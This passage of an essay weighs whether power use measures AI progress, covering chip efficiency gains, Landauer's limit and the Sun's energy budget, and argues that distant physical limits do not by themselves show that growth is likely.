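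Power is also a poor measure of computing. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, the same power would provide a thousand times as much computing in about 20 years. Better algorithms add to that. In the 1970s, Sagan treated information separately from power by proposing a second index, with letters for the amount of information a civilization has. Nielsen notes that Kardashev later listed information alongside power and the mass of what a civilization has built.

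Efficiency gains can't substitute for more energy forever, though. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation, over 200 million times as much. If an operation has to erase about 1,000 bits, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 240,000, which would take 37 years at 40% a year. After that, more computing would require more power unless engineers find ways to compute without erasing information. People may also respond to cheaper computing by buying more of it, so that energy use rises while efficiency improves.

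Proponents' strongest reply is that the physical limits lie far above present energy use. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, and nearly all the Sun's light misses the Earth. Because the universe has so much energy to spare, anyone who predicts that AI will soon level off needs to point to a closer limit, such as the time it takes to build power plants, the cost of chips or a lack of paying customers.

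This reply removes one reason to expect an early plateau but doesn't show that growth is likely. A very distant physical limit shows only that the ceiling of an S-curve *could* be high. World population and airspeed records both fell behind their trends while still far from the limits set by the planet's energy supply and the speed of light.
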